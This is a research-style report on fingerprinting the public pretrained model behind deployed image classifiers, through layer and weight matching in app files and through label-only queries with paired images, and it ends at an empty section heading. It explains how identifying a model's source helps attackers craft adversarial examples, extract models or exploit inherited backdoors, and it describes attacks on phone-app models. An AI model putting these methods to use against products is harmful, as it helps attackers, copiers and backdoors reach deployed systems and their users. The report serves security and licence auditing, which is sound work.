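# Identifying the public pretrained model behind a deployed AI system

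## Public pretrained models and the reasons to identify one behind a product

Many AI products are built on a pretrained model, which someone else has already trained on a large general dataset. A developer downloads the model, trains it a little further on examples of a specific task, and puts it in an app or online service, often without disclosing which model they started from. The finished model retains much of the original, and researchers have found several ways to identify which public model it came from. An attacker who knows this can study the public model for weaknesses that the product may share. A competitor can use the public model to copy much of the product's function, and the public model's owner can check whether anyone has broken its licence.

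In this report, the source model is the public pretrained model a product starts from, and the deployed model is the one running inside the product. *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2021), a study of how to recognise the source of an image classifier from its answers, calls them the teacher and the student. Computer-vision researchers often call the source model a backbone, and people who work on language models usually call it a base model.

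### What a developer copies

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the previous layer's output. Its architecture is the kinds, sizes and order of those layers. Its weights are the numbers the layers use in that arithmetic, and training adjusts them until the outputs are right often enough. Anyone can rebuild an architecture from a published description, but the weights come only from training, which is expensive.

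MobileNet V2, a small image network from Google, is a convenient example. *Transfer learning and fine-tuning*, a tutorial for Google's machine-learning toolkit TensorFlow, shows how to turn MobileNet V2 into a classifier of cats and dogs. The network starts from a colour picture of 160 by 160 pixels, or 76,800 numbers, and its layers reduce the picture step by step to a 5 by 5 grid with 1,280 numbers at each position. These numbers are features, measurements of the picture that training has made useful for telling one kind of object from another. In the original network, a final layer converts the features into scores for the 1,000 categories, such as jackfruit and syringe, of ImageNet, a research collection of 1.4 million images.

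That last layer is of little use for cats and dogs, so the developer drops it and keeps everything before it. Averaging over the grid gives 1,280 features per picture, and one new layer combines them into a single score, high for one animal and low for the other. The new layer has one weight per feature plus a constant, or 1,281 numbers. The file of copied layers is 9.4 megabytes, or somewhat over two million weights at four bytes each. Fewer than one in a thousand of the finished classifier's numbers are therefore the developer's own, and the rest are on a public website.

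A developer who trains only the new layer and leaves the copied layers unchanged is using the source model as a feature extractor. In fine-tuning, the developer also updates some or all of the copied weights, starting from their public values. The tutorial fine-tunes only the last few copied layers, since those hold the features most specific to the original task. According to the survey *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), developers usually fine-tune every layer only when the model is small. With large models, they more often update part of the model and freeze the rest.

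The deployed model is D(x) = C(F(x)), where x is the input, F is the copied layers and C is the new final ones. A feature extractor keeps F unchanged. Fine-tuning turns F into F′, which stays close to F if the further training was light. Much of the research on identifying source models, and on attacking products through them, depends on how close F′ stays to F.

### Why reuse is normal

The cats-and-dogs tutorial has 2,000 training pictures. ImageNet has 700 times as many, and a network with millions of weights needs a dataset on that scale to learn good features from scratch. TensorFlow's *Retraining an Image Classifier*, which builds a classifier for five species of flower in the same way, gives the two standard reasons for reusing a pretrained model: training from scratch takes a lot of labelled data and a lot of computing power. A lack of data is often reason enough. *Transfer learning*,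 a guide for Keras, another widely used toolkit, says people typically use the method when their dataset is too small to train a full-scale model. Pretraining also usually takes weeks to months of computing, according to Yang and colleagues, and a small company that wants to sort photographs has no reason to repeat it.

Developers find source models on model hubs, public sites such as TensorFlow Hub where anyone can download them. The largest is Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of 851,000 models and their download histories, describes it as the main worldwide platform for sharing open-weight models since 2019. Its *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. Those trending at the time included text, image and video generators, a translator, a speech synthesiser and a time-series forecaster, and ranged from 0.2 billion to 763 billion weights.

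Many of these three million are modified copies of others. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. By the summer the count was 151,448, with 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day, according to a later Hugging Face report quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research. Some derivatives are fine-tuned, and others are compressed versions, in which somebody has rounded the weights so that the model fits on a smaller machine. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of the popularity of open models, relies on Hugging Face's published data on which models serve as the base for others, although many uploads state no parent.

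There is no comparable register for commercial products. Hugging Face reports that startups frequently use open models as default components, but a model on a company's own server appears in no public list. Download counts are the nearest substitute, and they are very concentrated. The 200 most popular models, about 0.01% of those on the hub, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads, so a short list of candidates covers a good part of what developers are likely to have used. The counts are only a rough guide, because automated systems download small models repeatedly and so inflate the apparent number of people who chose them.

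### Adversarial examples and levels of access

Much of the interest in source models comes from the study of deliberate attacks on AI systems. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report on terminology for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes well-known cases in which altered images led vision systems to label stop signs as speed limit signs, misidentify people wearing glasses in high-security settings, and steer autonomous vehicles into oncoming lanes.

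Inputs of this kind are called adversarial examples. Suppose a classifier f correctly labels an input x as y. An adversarial example is an altered input x + δ that f labels differently, where δ is small by an agreed measure, such as the largest change to any one pixel. A person would normally still label the altered picture y. Some attackers want any wrong label, and others want a particular one, which is harder to get. An attacker who has the weights can calculate how each pixel affects the output and so find a harmful change efficiently. An attacker without them has to learn these effects from the outside, by trial and error.

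One way around this is transfer, in which an adversarial example made on one model also fools another. This works only sometimes. One common explanation is that networks trained on similar data rely on similar features and so make similar mistakes. A deployed model and its source share more than similar data, since most of the deployed model's layers began as copies of the source's.

Attacks are usually classified by how much the attacker knows. Yang and colleagues define white-box access as full knowledge of the model (architecture, weights, training method and training data) and black-box access as only the ability to send queries and read the results. Chen and colleagues divide black-box services into those that return every label with an exact confidence score, those that deliberately blur the scores, and those that return only the top label. Grey-box access, which Vassilev also includes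 in a NIST presentation, lies between white-box and black-box access and means the attacker knows part of the system. An attacker who identifies the source model knows a very large part of it.

Suppose the cats-and-dogs classifier sits behind an online service. A black-box attacker knows neither its architecture nor any of its two million weights. If the attacker learns that the source is MobileNet V2, and the developer froze the copied layers, the remaining unknowns are the 1,281 numbers in the new layer and the 2,000 private training pictures. The attacker must also guess where the developer cut the original network, but Chen and colleagues note that developers by convention keep the whole convolutional part, which is everything up to the final classifying layers.

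An attacker may be able to fool the product without knowing the weights of its final layers, C. These layers receive only the picture's features, F(x), so two pictures with the same features get the same answer whatever the weights of C are. An attacker who has F can therefore use a private copy of the public model to search for a picture that looks like a dog to a person but has nearly the features of a cat. The developer's service receives no queries until the picture is ready, so the developer sees nothing unusual before then.

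This argument is nearly exact for a feature extractor. Chen and colleagues go further and claim that an attacker who has identified the source can "effortlessly recover early layers" and then easily mount white-box attacks. That is too strong for a fine-tuned model, because the attacker has only the weights from before fine-tuning. How much the weights have changed since then depends on how many layers the developer unfroze, how long the further training lasted and how much the new task differs from the old one. The attacker's search still uses F, while the product computes F′. Only experiments, not arguments from the network's structure, can show whether the gap is small enough for an attack to work on the product.

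### Why people want to know the source

One reason to identify the public model behind a product is to find the product's weaknesses, and adversarial examples are only one kind. Chen and colleagues also mention membership inference, in which an attacker tests whether a particular record was in the training data. An attacker can also publish a pretrained model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that produces an answer the attacker chose, and developers who build on the model may inherit the trigger without knowing. Anyone who learns of such a flaw in a public model, whether to fix it or exploit it, will want to know which products contain it.

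Someone may want to identify a source model to help copy a product, for commercial as well as hostile reasons. Picking a good source model takes a lot of engineering effort, and Chen and colleagues count the choice as part of the developer's intellectual property, so a competitor gains something just by learning which model was used. The competitor gains more if it then attempts model extraction, which means rebuilding a model's weights or behaviour without being given the model. With the source model in hand, most of the rebuilding is done, and the competitor only has to reproduce what the developer added. Chen and colleagues tested this as a follow-up to their identification method and found that knowing the source made model extraction more effective.

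The remaining motive is auditing. The owner of a public model may have released it under a licence that forbids certain uses, or may not want it in a facial recognition system or a weapon classifier (both are Chen and colleagues' examples), and needs a way to find out who has used it. The owner can plant a pattern, called a watermark, in the model before release. But watermark designers and attackers are in an arms race, with new attacks breaking schemes that looked secure, and watermarks can't identify a model that was released without one. Identification from inherited behaviour requires no preparation before release. Chen and colleagues propose it as a complement to watermarks, and suggest that an independent forensic service could run the test.

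Chen and colleagues present a single procedure as both an attack and a forensic tool, and it works the same way regardless of who runs it or why. A developer who hides the source model from attackers therefore also hides it from the licence holder. An attacker who names the wrong source has wasted some queries and can try the next candidate, but an auditor who makes the same mistake has accused an innocent company. The auditor therefore needs to know how often a method reports a match for a model that was built from an entirely different source or trained from scratch. A high score at picking the right source from a fixed list does not measure this.

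### Where the evidence comes from

What an investigator can examine depends mostly on where the model runs. If it runs on the customer's phone, the model file is on the phone too, and the investigator can compare its layers and weights with those of public models. If it runs on the company's servers, the investigator may have only the model's answers, and looks for inputs to which models from one source respond in a recognisable way. Someone close enough to the machine can also measure the time a computation takes, the power it draws and the radio emissions it produces, all of which vary with the layers involved. Engineers call such leaks side channels. Names can also be clues. Derivatives on a hub often carry the parent's name in their titles, and a developer who has built a model into a product may not have renamed its layers, files or settings. Names are the easiest of these clues to read,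 but also the easiest for a developer to remove or fake.

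## Matching a model file to a public model by layers and weights

A model's layers and weights are harder to disguise than its names, because changing them changes the model. *Robustness of on-device Models* (Huang, Hu and Chen, 2021) compared the layers and weights of models in Google Play apps with those of public models, and raised the concern for phones. Later researchers have reused its measures, its 80% threshold and, unfortunately, one of its headline numbers.

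The three researchers downloaded 62,822 Android apps from categories that often involve images, such as photography, shopping and social networking. They unpacked each app and looked for models in the format of TensorFlow Lite, Google's toolkit for running models on phones (now called LiteRT). They loaded each model, ran it on random data and discarded any that failed. This left 267 models in 101 apps, and 108 of the models were in photography apps. All but 12 of the 267 were convolutional networks, the usual type for images. About one app in 620 had a model, but the search covered a single format and relied on developers keeping the usual file names, so the true number of apps with on-device AI was certainly higher.

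This kind of file holds nearly everything needed for a comparison. According to *SoK*, a survey of the security of AI on phones (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), it contains the model's structure, its trained weights, the form of its inputs and outputs, and extras such as lists of labels. Developers often compress the weights to save space, which affects the comparison.

### Comparing the layers

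Huang and colleagues begin by turning a model into a list with one entry per layer. Each entry gives the layer's name, the shape of its output and the type of number it uses. Their example is an early layer of MobileNet V1, the predecessor of the MobileNet V2 in the cats-and-dogs classifier:

MobilenetV1/Conv2d_0/Relu6, [1,112,112,32], uint8

The shape describes one picture as a grid of 112 by 112 positions, with 32 numbers at each position. The label uint8 means that each number is a whole number from 0 to 255.

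To compare two models, the researchers find the longest common subsequence of their lists, which is the longest series of entries that appears in both in the same order. The series can skip entries, so a layer inserted in the middle of a copied model does not spoil the rest of the match. The score is

structural similarity = 2 × matching layers ÷ total layers of both models

and runs from 0, for models with no layer in common, to 1, for identical lists.

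Suppose a developer takes a public model with 30 layers, removes the last two and adds three new ones, which makes 31. The 28 copied layers match, so the score is 2 × 28 ÷ (30 + 31), or 0.92. Huang and colleagues treat 0.8 or more as a close match, so this pair counts as one.

A second developer might use only the published design of the same model, keep the layer names, and train it from scratch on private data. That model would also score 0.92, although it contains none of the public weights. Changing the threshold would not distinguish the two models, because the score does not depend on the weights.

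The score can also miss real copies. Two entries match only if they have the same name, shape and number type, so a developer can reduce the score to zero by renaming every layer, which doesn't affect what the model does. Compression can also reduce the score to zero. *Smart App Attack* (Huang and Chen, 2022), a later paper by two of the researchers, illustrates the method with a layer that has the same name as the one above, but has 16 numbers at each position instead of 32 and uses the more precise float32 format instead of uint8. Both are the first layer of a MobileNet V1, but they do not match under the rule.

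A list of layers also records only their order, so it misses branches and connections that skip over several layers, which many networks have. *Visual Analysis of Neural Architecture Spaces for Summarizing Design Principles* (Yuan et al., 2022) represents each architecture as a graph, with layers as points and connections as arrows. It measures the difference between two architectures by the smallest amount of editing that turns one graph into the other. This is more accurate than comparing lists, but much slower to calculate.

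Huang and Chen changed the structural score in 2022 but kept the 80% threshold. Instead of using the common subsequence, they count the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one list into the other (the Levenshtein distance). They subtract this from the total number of layers in both models and divide by the same total. This makes it easier for two models to match. For example, two 50-layer models that agree at 30 positions and differ at the other 20 score 60 ÷ 100, or 0.6, under the original formula, which is no match. Twenty replacements turn one list into the other, so under the new formula they score (100 − 20) ÷ 100, or 0.8, which is a match. Two 50-layer models with no layers in common would still score 0.5.

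Huang and Chen chose the 80% threshold after a pilot study of apps whose models were fine-tuned copies of public ones. Because the study covered only true pairs, it can show how similar such pairs usually are, but not how many unrelated models would also pass, which an auditor needs to know.

### Comparing the weights

For pairs that score at least 0.8 on structure, Huang and colleagues go on to the weights. They pair the layers by position and subtract one layer's weights from the other's. If the result is zero, the layers are identical. The score is

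weight similarity = longest unbroken run of identical layers ÷ all layers compared

Developers usually freeze a single block of layers, starting from the input, so the length of the run of matching layers shows roughly where the developer began to retrain.

Huang and Chen built a classifier on MobileNet V2, which has 156 layers by their count. They froze the 154 layers below the final classifier and trained only new final layers, so the score was 154 ÷ 156, or 98.72%. A score this high suggests that the developer used the source model as a feature extractor, while a score in the middle suggests that they fine-tuned the later layers.

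In the invented 30-layer example, if the developer froze the first 20 layers and retrained the rest, the weight similarity over 30 positions is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. If the developer also retrained layer 11, nineteen layers are still exact copies, but the longest unbroken run is ten, so the score falls to 0.33. *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) drops the requirement of an unbroken run. Its formula counts every layer in the common subsequence whose weights are identical, doubles that count, and divides by the total layers of both models. The same pair then scores 2 × 19 ÷ 61, or 0.62, which better reflects how much the developer copied.

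Pairing layers by position causes another problem. If the developer adds one layer at the front, perhaps to rescale the image, every later layer moves down by one and is compared with the wrong partner. The structural score barely changes, but the weight score falls almost to zero. The iOS version avoids this too, because it lines up matching layers first.

A more serious weakness of both versions is that they test for exact equality. If a developer fine-tunes every layer, even lightly, almost every weight changes slightly and the score can fall to zero. Rounding the weights to fit the model on a phone has the same result. In either case the model derives from the public one, but its score is what one would expect for a model trained from scratch.

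### What the Android apps contained

Of the 267 models, 234 (87.64%) were structurally similar to at least one other model in the collection, and 213 of those had exactly the same weights as another. Most of this overlap is due to 182 models that were identical in structure and weights because they came directly from Mobile Vision, Google's toolkit of ready-made vision functions. The developers of those apps had not adapted a source model.

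Huang and colleagues graphed the other 52 similar models, linking two models if both of their similarity scores were above 0.8. A clustering algorithm sorted the graph into seven main groups, including image classification, object detection, segmentation and reading text in pictures. Three quarters of the highly similar models had the structure of MobileNet. Seven pairs from different apps were identical. One model in the Google Photos Go app was the same as a model in an app for GIFs, apart from one additional layer. The researchers suggest that such pairs come either from a shared public source or from one developer taking another's file. The weights would be the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which happened.

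To find public sources, Huang and colleagues set aside the 182 identical models and compared each of the remaining 85 with the 91 models then on TensorFlow Hub, keeping the nearest match for each. Forty-three of the 85 had a match above 80% on structure:

| Nearest TensorFlow Hub model | Task | App models |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet V1 and V2 | Image classification | 21 |
| Inception V3 | Image classification | 2 |
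| SqueezeNet | Image classification | 1 |
| COCO SSD MobileNet V1 | Object detection | 9 |
| Google Mobile Object Localizer | Object detection | 2 |
| DeepLabv3 | Image segmentation | 7 |
| PoseNet | Pose estimation | 1 |

MobileNet was the most common source. It accounted for 21 matches directly and nine more as the base of an object detector, so an investigator who tried MobileNet first would have been right about the architecture in 30 of 43 cases.

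The paper is inconsistent about its main result. Its introduction and conclusion report that 61.18% of the 85 models are more than 80% similar in structure to a TensorFlow Hub model. Its results section gives 43 models, or 50.59%, and the breakdown by task also adds up to 43. The introduction does mention 50.59%, but as the share of models that have more than 43.93% of their weights in common with a public model. The higher figure corresponds to 52 of 85. Subtracting the 182 identical models from the 234 that resemble another app's model also leaves 52, so the introduction may have confused similarity between apps with similarity to TensorFlow Hub. The figure of 43 is the better one to use because the breakdown by task supports it. The iOS study uses the higher figure, describing "over 60%" of models in industrial apps as structurally comparable to ones on TensorFlow Hub. It also omits that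 the percentage is a share of 85 models rather than all 267, of which the 43 matches make up 16%.

Far fewer models, only six of the 43 close matches, had a weight similarity above 95%, which is what a pure feature extractor would produce. Huang and colleagues list scores for ten of the MobileNet-based models, which they later attacked using the public originals. These must be weight scores, since all ten had already passed 80% on structure. They range from 30%, for an app that detects spoiled fruit, to 98%, for a medical app that identifies skin cancers. An app called Image Checker scores only 48%, even though it looks like an unmodified download. Its file has the name of Google's stock compressed MobileNet V1, and it sorts pictures into the ImageNet categories. The researchers may have compared it with a differently compressed release of the same model, but the paper doesn't explain the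 number.

The survey also found no close match for any model that handles text or speech. This is weak evidence about such models in general, because the researchers chose app categories that work with images, and 255 of their 267 models were convolutional networks. The lack of a match also doesn't show that a model is original. The other 42 models might have come from public collections the researchers did not search, or from TensorFlow Hub by a route that changed the layer names.

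### iPhone apps and more recent counts

Hu and colleagues extended the work to iPhones, where app files are harder to obtain. By the end of September 2022 they had 2,907 apps: 2,312 top-rated free ones, 205 from searches for typical AI features, and 390 whose Android versions contained models. They found 1,883 working models in 334 of the 2,907 apps. The way they chose the apps inflates the overall rate. Among the top-rated free apps alone, 190 contained models, or about 8%.

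The most common format on iPhones was Apple's Core ML. Hu and colleagues could read the structure of a Core ML model but not its weights, so where possible they converted the Android version of the app's model to Core ML and compared the two files. Otherwise, they looked for models with the same structure, ran them on the same inputs, and counted them as the same model only if the outputs were exactly equal. This output test works for exact copies but would miss a fine-tuned copy, because its outputs would differ.

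By these tests, 332 of the 1,883 iPhone models (17.63%) were the same as a model in the Android version of the app. For 62 of them, the developer had used Core ML on the iPhone and TensorFlow Lite on Android, so the weights hidden in the iPhone file could be read from the Android file. Hu and colleagues used this to build adversarial examples for ten Core ML models without needing to identify a public source, with an average success rate of 75%.

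An investigator who can't read the model in one version of an app may do better with the other, and sometimes the iPhone version is easier. In a close study of 226 iPhone models, 24 had Android counterparts that had been compressed or obfuscated for protection. In the same study, a file called SSDOcr, for reading text in images, appeared in a parcel tracker, an employee scheduling app and a ticket shop. The matching name suggests a common supplier, but confirming this would require comparing the weights.

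The largest count of models in apps is from *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), whose title is short for "systematization of knowledge" and is shared by many security surveys. They collected about 210,000 Android app packages dating from 2020 onwards and found 16,500 models. They then computed a hash of each file, a short code that is the same for identical files, and found only about 3,000 distinct models. Each distinct model therefore appeared more than five times on average, so the heavy duplication that Huang and colleagues saw was not limited to their small sample. Only around 7% of the collection were pure TensorFlow models, so a search limited to Google's formats would now miss a lot. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a systematic review of research up to December 2025, still lists this as the largest set of apps in any attack study.

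*LLMAID* (Liu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to recognise AI components in Android apps by their names. It identified 1,366 apps with AI, and computer vision accounted for 54.80% of the components. These figures are a poor guide to how many apps contain a model file, because the study preselected apps by their store descriptions and also counted calls to cloud services. They do suggest that vision is still the largest field, as it was in 2021.

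In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) studied the models that Apple builds into its operating systems. They counted 320 model files on one test device running iOS 26.1, for jobs such as speech, search ranking and power management. Across several Apple platforms and versions, they collected 1,137 model files and related items. About a third of these had readable weights, so it is no longer safe to assume that a Core ML model's weights are hidden.

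In their comparison between platforms, 51 of 100 compiled models on Apple TV were byte-for-byte identical to a copy on another platform, and a hash finds these immediately. Three others had the same names as models elsewhere but different hashes. They differed only in an internal build label, and their weight files were identical. A fourth model with a shared name, which scores highlights, was a different model. Anyone matching files should therefore hash the weights separately from the rest and treat a shared name only as a hint.

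### Searching thousands of architectures at once

Huang and colleagues had 85 app models and 91 candidates, or 7,735 pairs to compare. Hugging Face now has over three million models, so comparing one file with each of them would be slow. Pei, Dong and colleagues (2023) developed a search engine for this kind of problem in *Neural Architecture Retrieval*, although they meant it to help researchers find related designs, not to trace products.

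Researchers collected 12,517 real architectures from Hugging Face and PyTorch Hub, for tasks that included image classification, translation and speech recognition. For each one they extracted the computation graph, in which every point is an operation, such as a multiplication or an average, and every arrow shows where its result goes. Renaming the layers does not change the graph. The graph also keeps the branches and the connections that skip layers, which a list of layers loses.

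These graphs vary widely in size, and comparing whole graphs can miss an obvious relationship. For example, the image networks ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 have the same building blocks, but ResNet-101 repeats them more often, so their whole graphs look quite different. Pei and colleagues therefore look for the blocks first. They label each point according to its neighbours, then relabel it according to its neighbours' labels, and repeat the relabelling a few times so that each label describes a wider piece of the graph. Recurring series of labels mark the repeated blocks. The researchers then replace every block with a single point, which produces a much smaller graph of how the blocks fit together.

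A neural network turns this small graph into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Pei and colleagues train it to give similar embeddings to models of the same family and dissimilar ones to models of different families. To search, they compute the unknown model's embedding and rank the stored embeddings by their cosine similarity to it, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The slow steps run only once per model, so each search is quick.

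The method was tested with a tenth of the real architectures held back as queries. Mean reciprocal rank gives a query 1 if the first result is correct, a half if the first correct result is second, and so on. On this measure, the method scored 0.825 over the top 20 results, against 0.756 and 0.737 for two standard graph networks. On mean average precision, which counts all the correct results and not only the first, it scored 0.593 over the top 20, slightly below the 0.598 of the simpler standard network. It did better than both over the top 50 and top 100. The improvement is modest, and the search is not yet reliable.

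Pei and colleagues assigned the real models to families using fragments of their names, such as "former", "conv" and "roberta". They counted a result as correct if it belonged to the right family, so the scores measure how well the search recognises a type of design. The graph, the embedding and the test do not use weights.

### Why the same architecture does not mean the same weights

RoBERTa, for example, is a language model that Facebook researchers made in 2019 by training the architecture of BERT, an earlier Google model, from scratch with more data and a different procedure. They left the architecture almost unchanged, so a search by computation graph would group the two models together. That match would reflect their similar design, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that RoBERTa contains Google's weights.

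This often happens with popular designs. Common toolkits can build MobileNet with either random starting weights or Google's pretrained ones. Two developers can also start from different pretrained versions of the same architecture, one trained on ImageNet and the other on a different set of pictures. The 43 close matches in the Android survey could include models of all these kinds, because they were matched by structure. Only some of the 43 also have the high weight scores that establish copying.

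Exact agreement between weights is strong evidence of a common origin because models have so many weights. Training normally starts from random numbers, so two separate runs end with different weights even on the same data. Even on the generous assumption that two independent models had a one in ten chance of agreeing on any given weight, their chance of agreeing on all of a layer with 1,000 weights would be one in 10^1,000. A single such match would be enough to show that two models have a common origin. However, many layers, such as those that average or reshape their input, have no weights, and a program that counts them as identical will find some agreement between any two models of the same design. Huang and colleagues report that app models always had some layers in common with their public counterparts, but do not say how they treated layers without weights, so a low score in their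 survey is hard to interpret.

Two models that share a layer may both descend from a third. Some model families have more than a hundred thousand derivatives on Hugging Face, so the nearest match in a search may be a sibling of the deployed model and not its parent. This may not matter much to an attacker, because a sibling has many of the same features, but it can decide a licence holder's case, because the terms may differ between derivatives.

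Different weights, however, prove very little. A fully fine-tuned or compressed copy may share no exact weights with the original and still be much closer to it than an independent model would be. To catch such copies, an investigator has to measure how close the weights are instead of counting equal ones, as researchers who trace the lineage of language models do. Zero is a natural cut-off for a count of equal weights, but closeness has none, so the investigator also needs to know how close two independently trained models of the same design usually are.

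## Identifying the source of an image classifier from its answers

When a model runs on a company's server, comparing its answers directly with the public model's does not work, because the developer has changed the labels. MobileNet V2 has 1,000 labels, while the cats-and-dogs classifier built on it has two. But the two models share most of their layers, so two pictures with the same features in one model will have the same features in the other.

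Chen and colleagues turned this into a test that uses only the predicted label. Many real services return only that label, without scores, according to *Examining the Threat Landscape* (2025), a study of how people copy image classifiers.

### Pairs of pictures with the same features

The developer's final layers receive only a picture's features, F(x), so the deployed model gives the same label to any two pictures x and x′ with the same features. The investigator doesn't need to know the weights of the final layers or what the labels mean.

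For each candidate source, Chen and colleagues take an ordinary photograph x and use their own copy of the public model to search for an artificial picture x′ whose features are as close as possible to those of x. The result usually looks nothing like the photograph. For example, a photo of a plane and a patch of abstract noise might have nearly the same features in the image network VGG16 but quite different features in ResNet18, because the two networks have different weights. The search doesn't involve the product, and the same pairs can be used to test any classifier that may have that source.

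The researchers then send both pictures of each pair to the deployed model and see whether the labels agree. For each candidate source they calculate

matching proportion = pairs whose two pictures get the same label ÷ pairs sent

The candidate with the highest proportion is the answer, unless that proportion is below a threshold, in which case the test reports no match.

The threshold has to be higher than the agreement expected by chance. A classifier that chose among c labels at random would give two pictures the same label with probability 1/c. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 1.5/c or 0.3, whichever is larger. This gives 0.75 for two classes and 0.3 for ten, where 1.5/c is only 0.15.

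Suppose a classifier has ten classes, and an investigator sends it 100 pairs for each of three candidates. For MobileNet V2, 82 pairs agree, compared with 17 for ResNet18 and 12 for VGG16. Since 0.82 is the highest proportion and well above the threshold of 0.3, the test identifies MobileNet V2 as the source. If MobileNet V2 had not been on the list, the highest proportion would have been 0.17, and the test would have reported no match. If a classifier answered at random, about 10 pairs in 100 would agree, and the count would reach 30 less than once in a million attempts.

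Chen and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.3 by experiment. They trained extra classifiers on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures in ten classes, and left some of the true sources off the list. They then looked for a threshold that let them identify most of the true sources while naming few false ones. Because they used only one ten-class task, other tasks might need a different threshold.

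### Results on 126 classifiers

The main experiment used seven public models: DenseNet121, MobileNet V2, ResNet18, VGG16, VGG19 and two versions of AlexNet. From each model, the researchers built three classifiers with different final layers for each of six tasks, 126 classifiers in all. The tasks included telling dogs from cats, reading handwritten digits, sorting small photographs into 100 categories and tagging faces with 40 attributes. All the copied layers stayed frozen. The photographs for the pairs came from a public collection that did not overlap with any of the models' training data.

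The correct source had the highest matching proportion for all 126 classifiers. This result is more impressive because the candidates included two AlexNets, which have the same architecture but were trained by different groups. Comparing layer lists would not have separated them, but their features differ enough for the pairs to do so. Fifty pairs per candidate, or 700 pictures for the seven candidates, were enough for a perfect score.

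The results were worse when the true source was not on the list. Chen and colleagues built 18 classifiers on GoogLeNet, which they left out of the candidates, and the test correctly reported no match for 13 of them. They also trained 36 classifiers from scratch, with the same architectures as the AlexNet and ResNet18 classifiers, and the test reported no match for 31. It therefore gave a false match for ten of the 54, or nearly one in five. That error rate is far too high for a licence holder who intends to accuse someone. The sample is also small, and GoogLeNet was the only pretrained source left out.

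### Why the deep layers carry the fingerprint

A developer can cut the source network earlier than usual. Chen and colleagues tested this by dividing each network into blocks and building new classifiers without the last one or two. The tester did not know where the cut was. The test identified all 126 sources when one block was missing and 83 (65.87%) when two were missing.

Their explanation is that early layers respond to edges, dots and textures, which are much the same in any network trained on images, while later layers respond to complex patterns and objects, and depend more on how the particular network was trained. An artificial picture can match a photograph in the early layers only if it has nearly the same edges and textures in the same places, so it ends up looking like the photograph. Chen and colleagues' artificial pictures made from early blocks still contain a recognisable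 plane, while those made from late blocks are abstract patterns. Any decent classifier will give a photograph and a near copy the same label, so the labels for pairs made from early layers match even when the candidate is wrong.

Fine-tuning also weakens the test. If it has changed the product's layers, F′, from the public F, the two pictures in a pair no longer have the same features and may get different labels. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned between one and five blocks of each network, and the test's accuracy generally fell as they fine-tuned more blocks.

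Fine-tuning the later blocks weakened the test only slightly for the AlexNet and VGG networks, but for ResNet18, MobileNet V2 and DenseNet121 it sharply narrowed the gap between the best candidate and the runner-up. Those three networks have batch normalisation, a type of layer that rescales features using a running average and variance of the data it has processed. Fine-tuning on new pictures gradually replaces the old averages, which can shift the features substantially. Chen and colleagues suggest this as a possible cause but did not test it separately, for example by fine-tuning the same networks with the averages fixed.

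How far the weights move seems to matter as much as how many of them the developer retrains. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned four or five blocks, they used much smaller training steps to keep training stable, and the accuracy of identifying the source model sometimes rose again. The source may therefore be easier to identify when a developer retrains the whole network in very small steps than when they retrain only the last few blocks in large ones.

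### How false matches arise

The chance agreement is 1/c when a classifier spreads its answers evenly over the labels. Real classifiers often favor some labels when the pictures are unlike anything in their training data. Suppose a handwritten-digit classifier answers "1" for 60% of photographs and noise patterns, and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine digits. Two unrelated pictures then get the same label about 38% of the time (0.36 from the digit 1 and about 0.02 from the others). This is above the threshold of 0.3, so every candidate looks like a match.

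Chen and colleagues found that some classifiers scored high for a pretrained model they were not built on. One digit classifier built on VGG19 had a matching proportion of 0.86 for pairs made on AlexNet. Tasks with few classes have a similar problem. Three dogs-and-cats classifiers built on VGG16 scored 0.66, 0.76 and 0.86 for pairs made on VGG19, while the equivalent classifiers with 100 classes scored 0.13, 0.04 and 0.08. The threshold for two classes is 0.75, so if VGG16 had not been on the list of candidate models, two of the three dogs-and-cats classifiers would have produced a false match.

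To deal with this, Chen and colleagues added a check. They discard the agreeing pairs that have the most common label and count the rest. Suppose a classifier gives out labels at random, some more often than others. The second most common label has a probability of at most 1/2, because the most common label is at least as likely and the two can't add up to more than 1. Each agreement on a label other than the most common therefore has a probability of at most 1/2, and K of them have a probability of at most (1/2)^K. For K = 7 this is 1/128, which is below 1%, so the researchers accept a result only if at least seven pairs remain. If 86 pairs agreed and 82 of them had the label "1", only four would remain, and the investigator would have to send more pairs.

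The table gives the results for the 126 classifiers, with pairs made from ordinary photographs.

| Pairs per candidate | Pictures sent for seven candidates | Correct source ranked highest | Results that passed the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 50 | 0 |
| 5 | 70 | 106 | 0 |
| 10 | 140 | 120 | 32 |
| 20 | 280 | 123 | 97 |
| 50 | 700 | 126 | 125 |
| 100 | 1,400 | 126 | 126 |

Every result that passed the check was correct, even when the researchers had no photographs and started from random pixels. In that case, the test ranked the correct source highest for only 82 classifiers after 100 pairs, and the check accepted 41 results.

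The check protects against a classifier whose answers contain no information, but it may still accept a wrong source. For example, a classifier built on VGG16 may give varied and consistent answers to VGG19 pairs because the two networks are similar. All 126 classifiers in the table had their true source on the list, so the table can't show how many of the ten false matches the check would have removed.

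The test often fails to separate closely related sources, such as a model and a fine-tuned version of it. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues took three public models, fine-tuned a copy of each to add a backdoor, and included all six as candidate sources. The test found the right source for 19 of 27 classifiers built on the backdoored versions and 15 of 27 built on the clean ones. Both results are well above the four or five that guessing among six would give.

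### What scores and response times add

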